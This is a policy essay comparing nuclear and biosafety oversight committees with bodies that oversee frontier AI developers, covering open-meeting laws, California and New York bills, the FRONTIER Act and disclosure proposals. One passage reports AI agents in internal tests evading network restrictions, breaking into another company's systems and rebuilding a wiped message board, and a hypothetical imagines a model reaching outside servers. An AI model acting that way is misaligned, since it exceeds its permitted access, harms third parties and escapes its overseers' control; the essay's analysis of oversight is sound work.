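Vacancies have harmed the board more than the quarrels have, because they left it without a quorum for at least eight months of 2025. The Diablo Canyon committee, which has two fewer seats, avoided a vacancy in 2013 because Budnitz was willing to stay and could do so without a new appointment.

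### Committees inside the laboratory

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires any institution it funds for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA to have a biosafety committee. The requirement covers all such work there, including privately funded projects. The committee must approve many experiments before they begin, and the most dangerous ones also need NIH's permission. So, unlike the two nuclear bodies, a biosafety committee can stop work by refusing approval.

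However, the institution appoints the committee. It must have at least five members, including two who have no other connection with the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. On a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, the three insiders can outvote the two outsiders and, unless local rules prevent it, form a quorum without them. The outsiders can object and ask for an explanation, but they cannot block an experiment alone.

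NIH encourages institutions to open their biosafety committees' meetings to the public where privacy and commercial secrets allow, but does not require it. People who wanted to read the minutes used to have to request them, but institutions must post approved minutes online for meetings held from 1 June 2025 onwards. That year NIH also began publishing the committees' membership lists and started a wider review of its biosafety rules. Members can still speak privately while the public sees what they approved, although an institution may leave awkward details out of the minutes it writes about its own committee.

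### The three compared

| | Diablo Canyon committee | Defense nuclear board | Biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 3 | 5 | 5 or more |
| Who appoints | Three state officials, one seat each | The president, with Senate consent | The institution it reviews |
| Private talk about pending business | None between members | Any two members; more with a published summary | No limit in NIH's rules, though state law may add one |
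| Public record | Broadcast meetings; annual report with the company's reply | Recommendations and the government's replies | Minutes online since June 2025 |
| Power to stop work | None | None | Can refuse approval |

The institution doing the work appoints the members of the body with the most power over it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is similar, since it can halt a release but is part of the organisation. Its members can speak freely, and NIH's rule on minutes would be a modest addition. The committee could publish what it decided and who took part, with dangerous details removed, while keeping its discussions closed.

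### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Like these institutions, AI developers hold most of the technical evidence. Budnitz's team learned about the 90-minute delay because PG&E had recorded it and was required to talk to them. An AI overseer would likewise depend on a developer's test records, and would need the right to question the people who ran the tests.

Severe harm is also rare in both fields, which makes it hard to tell whether oversight works. Diablo Canyon's reactors have run since the mid-1980s without a major accident, but most American nuclear plants have no committee like Diablo Canyon's and have not had one in that time either. The committee's record shows that three people can keep a public body going for decades under a strict open-meeting law, but it is much weaker evidence of how many accidents they prevented.

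The comparison between nuclear plants and AI developers is weakest on how quickly oversight must act. A PG&E representative told KCBX (2026) that the company needs about two years to buy fuel, so the committee has long warning of major decisions about the plant. Frontier developers may release several models in that time. Three public meetings a year are enough for a committee that follows the same machines for decades, but an AI oversight body that has to respond to a bad test result before a release would need a way to meet within days.

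Secrecy is also harder to manage at AI developers. The Diablo Canyon committee can hear about pumps, valves and emergency drills in public because much of a reactor's design is familiar to engineers elsewhere, and federal law protects the sensitive parts. When PG&E claims that a document is confidential and the committee disagrees, an arbitrator decides. A public discussion of how an AI model helped a tester plan a biological attack could be dangerous, and only a few people outside the company may be able to judge what to withhold.

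A nuclear plant also has one site, with neighbours who have a strong reason to attend its meetings. A released AI model runs in many data centres for users worldwide. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and no committee can inspect or switch off every copy. Biosafety oversight covers many sites by giving each institution its own committee, which works because a dangerous experiment usually happens in a particular laboratory. For AI, the equivalent point of control is the developer, before release.

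Advisory powers are also enough for the Diablo Canyon committee because the NRC licenses the plant, keeps an inspector there and can order it to shut down. If a three-member AI committee had the same powers and there were no such regulator, it could tell the public that a model was dangerous, but the company could still release it.

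## Which AI oversight bodies must meet in public, and what the others disclose

The Diablo Canyon committee deliberates in public because its charter places it under California's open-meeting law. The bodies that now oversee frontier AI developers have no such charter. Whether a body must meet in public depends on who created it and who appoints its members, not on how dangerous the product it oversees is. The Trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can therefore meet in private, although the California board that licenses barbers must meet in public.

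### Legal origin

| Body | Example | Does an open-meeting law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Company board or board committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | No |
| Charity that controls a developer | OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Outside trust | Anthropic's Trust | No |
| Evaluator working under contract | A testing firm that a developer hires | No |
| Federal advisory committee | National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee | Yes, the Federal Advisory Committee Act |
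| Commission created by statute | The board proposed in California's SB 1047 | Usually |
| Single official | A state attorney general | No, because one person cannot hold a meeting |

Charitable status does not make the OpenAI Foundation a public body, but the foundation must publish an annual tax return that lists its directors and their pay and states whether the board kept minutes. It can keep the minutes private.

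Evaluators could become more like regulators without becoming public bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. In return, developers would be shielded from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The president would not appoint these bodies' members, so the federal Sunshine Act would not cover them. Ball wants several bodies to compete, and developers might choose the one that discloses least. His plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a legislature could also require bodies to publish their decisions as a condition of authorisation.

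Federal advisory committees have to meet in public. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414*, the Secretary of Commerce must charter the national AI committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Rules under that Act normally require 15 days' notice of a meeting, and an agency can close a meeting on the same grounds as under the Sunshine Act. The rules also let members gather information and analyse issues together before a meeting, however small the committee. Although a three-member advisory panel could only advise, two of its members could therefore study a worrying test result together, which two members of a three-member commission could not safely do.

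Congress can also create a commission outside both laws. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan AI commission and cites the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. That commission had ten members. Congress exempted it from the advisory committee law but told it to hold public hearings where appropriate. Letting members decide when to meet in public works for a body that writes recommendations once, but a permanent body that rules on particular companies has more need of a fixed rule.

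### California's Board of Frontier Models

In 2024 the California legislature passed *SB 1047*, which would have created a public commission for frontier AI and required developers to assess their models for the risk of catastrophic harm, take reasonable care to prevent it and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he acknowledged the risks, according to the California Assembly.

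| Version of the bill | Seats on the board | Seats the Governor fills | Members who may talk privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | No board | None | Does not apply |
| 3 July 2024 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sent to the Governor | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In June, *CA SB1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology, with no board above it. Assembly committee amendments then put the division under a new Board of Frontier Models, which had five members in the July text. The Governor would have chosen one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and each house of the legislature would have chosen one.

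In the final version, the board would have had nine members. The Governor would have appointed one member from the open-source community, one from the industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two AI academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would probably have had to come from a smaller company or sell their shares.

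The board's duties shrank as its membership grew. In the July version, the board would have supervised a division that reviewed developers' safety certifications, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on violations. The final version dropped the division and left the board mainly to approve regulations and guidance written by another state agency. Developers would have sent incident reports within 72 hours to the Attorney General, who could also have read the unredacted audits and sued.

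California's Bagley-Keene Act would have applied to the board because the bill did not exempt it. Any four of the nine members could have discussed a draft regulation privately, provided that nobody passed the conversation on to a fifth. Two separate groups of four could have done this, leaving the ninth member out until the public meeting. The Governor's five appointees would have been a majority, so they could not have met privately as a group. However, they would have served at the Governor's pleasure, and the Act would not have stopped the Governor's staff from telling each of them separately what the Governor wanted.

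These limits would have done little to hinder the nine-member board. Bagley-Keene requires ten days' notice of an ordinary meeting, which hardly matters for regulations that come up once a year. Public debate about which models the law should cover might also have been useful. The five-member board in the July version would have found the same rules harder to follow, because the staff it supervised would have handled incident reports and developers' confidential papers. Whether or not the drafters intended it, the final bill gave the secret and urgent work to one elected official and left the nine-member board with work it could do in public.

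### Laws and bills that rely on one official

None of the main laws and bills since then gives a commission power over developers. California's *SB 53* sends reports of serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from the public records law. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours. The law also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, as the California Assembly explains, but the consortium does not oversee developers. SB 1047 had proposed 14 seats for the same consortium.

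In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to put oversight in an office of the Department of Financial Services. A single superintendent heads that department, so the office has no quorum and holds no open meetings.

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Under Secretary, and expert panels would advise on granting and revoking those licences. The panels are the only multi-member bodies with a role in oversight under the bill, which leaves their size and procedure to later regulations. If they included outside experts, the advisory committee law would probably apply, unless Congress exempted them.

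Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court.

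One official can act without finding a quorum, closing a meeting or persuading a colleague, but the decision then depends on that official's judgement. According to a LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without any particular process. Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so nobody else could step in on that ground if the Secretary refused. Congress would receive every order, but the summary includes no duty to report a decision not to issue one.

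Two recent events show why that matters. In September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family had influenced his decisions about a chip-smuggling case, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have not established that the holdings did. On a five-member commission, a member with a possible conflict could step aside and let the other four decide.

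The other bills WLRN describes would require shutdown methods, ban "superintelligence" or call for guidelines for AI agents, and none, as described, would create a commission. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a hearing in November. By December his co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might go ahead without him. The changes Lau and colleagues list expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place, but do not add a commission.

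### What members could not say in public

If Congress created a commission, much of its work would be awkward to discuss in public. The Sunshine Act's exemptions cover most of that work, though sometimes under a less obvious exemption.

Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case for open-meeting rules. If a test shows that a model can correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a virus, the exemption for classified information might not apply, because a private company's test result is not automatically classified. The commission would then have to treat the result as the company's confidential commercial information, unless Congress wrote a secrecy requirement into the commission's founding law. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers remove details from their published reports to protect public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but that provision doesn't cover meetings.

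An unrepaired security flaw raises a similar problem for a shorter time. If the commission planned to order a repair, it could argue that early disclosure would frustrate the order because attackers could use the flaw first. Once the developer had fixed the flaw, that argument would no longer apply, and the commission could release the transcript.

Developers could overuse the trade-secrets exemption, since they have an interest in calling every embarrassing test result a secret. An AI commission would need an arbitrator to settle disputes over these claims, as Diablo Canyon's committee has.

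A commissioner's public doubts could also move Anthropic's share price. Under the Sunshine Act, only agencies that regulate currencies, securities, commodities or financial institutions can close a meeting because it might set off financial speculation. An AI commission would have to use the exemption for commercial information or the one for disclosures that would frustrate a planned action. It could also meet after the market closes, which would at least give everyone the same chance to read the decision.

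California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself allow a California board to close its meetings. The Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act allows closed sessions only where it expressly authorises them.

### An urgent decision by five members

The Sunshine Act's standard meeting notice is seven days, while OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

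The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers can stop a model without waiting for any board. The board decides whether the halt continues and what the company must do before restarting. OpenAI's pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October 2026, so a public commission could have given a week's notice and still met before the restart.

Noticing a problem can also take far longer than deciding what to do about it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A week's notice would have added little to that delay. But a week was too long when OpenAI wiped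 a message board that the agents had been using, because they built another within days of the tests restarting.

Suppose Congress has created a five-seat commission with a fixed quorum of three and no vacancies, and a majority of the members taking part can halt a model. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, staff learn that a model under test has reached another company's servers, and they email the facts to all five members. The chair can immediately phone one colleague and agree on a halt, but if a third member joins the conversation, it becomes a meeting.

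Staff then arrange the lawyer's certificate and the notice, and collect the votes to meet that evening and to close the meeting. Each vote needs three members. The members hold a recorded call at perhaps 7.30 p.m., so the Act would delay a well-prepared commission by an hour or two. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hold the same call at 6.05 p.m. without the votes, the certificate or the recording.

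The rules work less well if only three members can be reached. Closing the meeting takes all three votes, but halting the model takes only two, so one member who sides with the company can block a private call. That member would lose 2–1 by joining and voting against the halt, but can leave the other two without a quorum by refusing to take part. A written vote avoids the closure rules but still requires a quorum.

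If each of the five members independently has a 70% chance of being reachable within an hour, at least three will be reachable 83.7% of the time, and at least one 99.8% of the time. This is a good reason to let any single member order a 72-hour halt, which would lapse unless a quorum confirmed it. A member acting alone is not holding a meeting, so the order could go out immediately.

The rule would cause more false alarms. If each member would wrongly halt a safe model 5% of the time after a given warning, at least one of the five would do so 22.6% of the time. The developer would lose up to three days each time. That delay seems acceptable for stopping agents that have broken out of a test, but less so for a vague worry about next month's release. The rule should probably cover only a short list of emergencies.

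### What developers' frameworks promise

Private bodies can skip all these steps, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose or have to publish. Each large developer has a public policy, called a framework, on how it will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

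OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports and lets the board reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received safety reports but had no risk committee, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored highest on having an oversight body outside the board, with 75% for the Trust, while Google DeepMind scored 10% and the other ten companies scored zero.

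Stelling and colleagues based these scores on whether companies had published commitments, not on how good the commitments were, and they note that a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, which might explain Naver's result.

Anthropic's 25% is also out of date, because its board now has a safety and risk committee. One of the committee's two directors can block any decision, but a higher score would not show that. Stelling and colleagues explain the board scores by whether a body exists and what it may do. They do not mention its size, quorum or voting rule, so a committee of two and a committee of nine could score the same.

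The most worrying disclosure result is that all 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A reader who sees a favourable outside evaluation therefore cannot rule out that the company held back a worse one.

Frameworks also change quickly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

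### What private bodies could publish

Securities law now requires Anthropic, as a listed American company, to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director left over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must describe the disagreement. This would make a protest resignation from its board hard to hide. The rule does not cover the Trust's members, who are not directors, or OpenAI, which has not listed its shares.

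Private bodies could voluntarily disclose more. Publishing minutes would take the least extra work, because most boards already keep them. The Trust could publish who attended, what subjects it discussed and what it decided, leaving out dangerous details. But the body writes its own minutes, and its lawyers will want them short in case someone sues. The public would learn almost nothing from an entry like "The trustees discussed model safety," even though it would count as disclosing the subject.

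Publishing votes with reasons is harder to turn into a formality. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee cleared a model 3–2, outside researchers could learn from a written dissent what to test next. But members who expect their votes to be published may start choosing the option least likely to draw criticism, as some of the Federal Reserve's newer members seem to have done. The committee could reduce this effect by publishing votes several months after a release, when people know more about how the model behaved.

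The Federal Reserve's five-year delay for transcripts would be too long for AI oversight. Developers replace their models so often that a five-year-old transcript would concern a model few people still use. Several of the Trust's members have left within a year or two, and a member who expects to do the same has little reason to fear a transcript released in five. A delay of 12 to 18 months would have more effect on how members behave, though it would also be more likely to expose a security flaw that someone could still exploit. Companies would resist any verbatim record, because opponents in a lawsuit could demand it.

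Annual reports suit facts that change slowly. The Trust could state its quorum, its vacancies, how often it met, and whether Anthropic had refused it any information in a page or two. Outsiders can't find most of this now. But an annual report comes too late to affect a release, and a body that chooses what to report can leave out its worst moment of the year. Diablo Canyon's committee prints the company's reply alongside its recommendations, which makes it harder for either side to leave something out.

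A decision register lists each decision when the body makes it. Entries that give only the date, subject and result would reveal few secrets, and a gap would be easy to notice. The obvious way for a body to cheat is to define "decision" narrowly. For example, a register that covered only releases would omit the earlier choices that made a release almost inevitable, such as which dangers to test for.

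### Public summaries with the evidence held elsewhere

*Who Can Say No?* describes the register in more detail. A developer would open a record before acting on each important decision. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also show whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision and, later, what happened. The public would see only a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, who overrode any warning, and what the outcome was. An independent supervisor inside the company would hold the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

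This solves part of the secrecy problem. The public could learn that a senior manager released a model despite a warning about a virus, without learning how to make the virus. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose does not exist yet. It would have employee-level access, money from a fund that all participating laboratories pay into, and authority to halt certain actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside it could stop anything. Until a supervisor is in place, the company would keep the evidence and write the summary, and readers would have to trust both. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and propose publication as a first step, followed by a contract and then a law.

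It also proposes a separate private body to judge whether the companies' published answers are adequate. This body would have five to seven members, with at least one each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund being judged could have a seat. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one (three of four on a body of five, or four of six on a body of seven). With five seats, any vacancy would leave one of these fields unrepresented. The plan sets no quorum.

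Its funding rule, which caps each contributor at 20% of the money, could also be fragile. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with five laboratories. If nobody else paid, each would have to give exactly a fifth, and one withdrawal would break the rule. Contributions from investors, which the plan allows, would make this less likely.

Nobody has tested the scheme. The paper supports it with fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, but acknowledges that these are illustrations, not proof that the methods will work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

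*Who Can Say No?* asks for the named decision-maker to be a person, "not a committee". This suits a chief executive better than a board, because when five directors vote 3–2 to release a model, no single person has made the decision. A board could name everyone in the majority, which would be more accurate but would spread the blame that the proposal tries to concentrate. On a small body, naming one person can also identify another. If Anthropic's two-member committee published that one director was responsible for a decision and that someone on the committee had challenged it, readers would know that the other director was the challenger.
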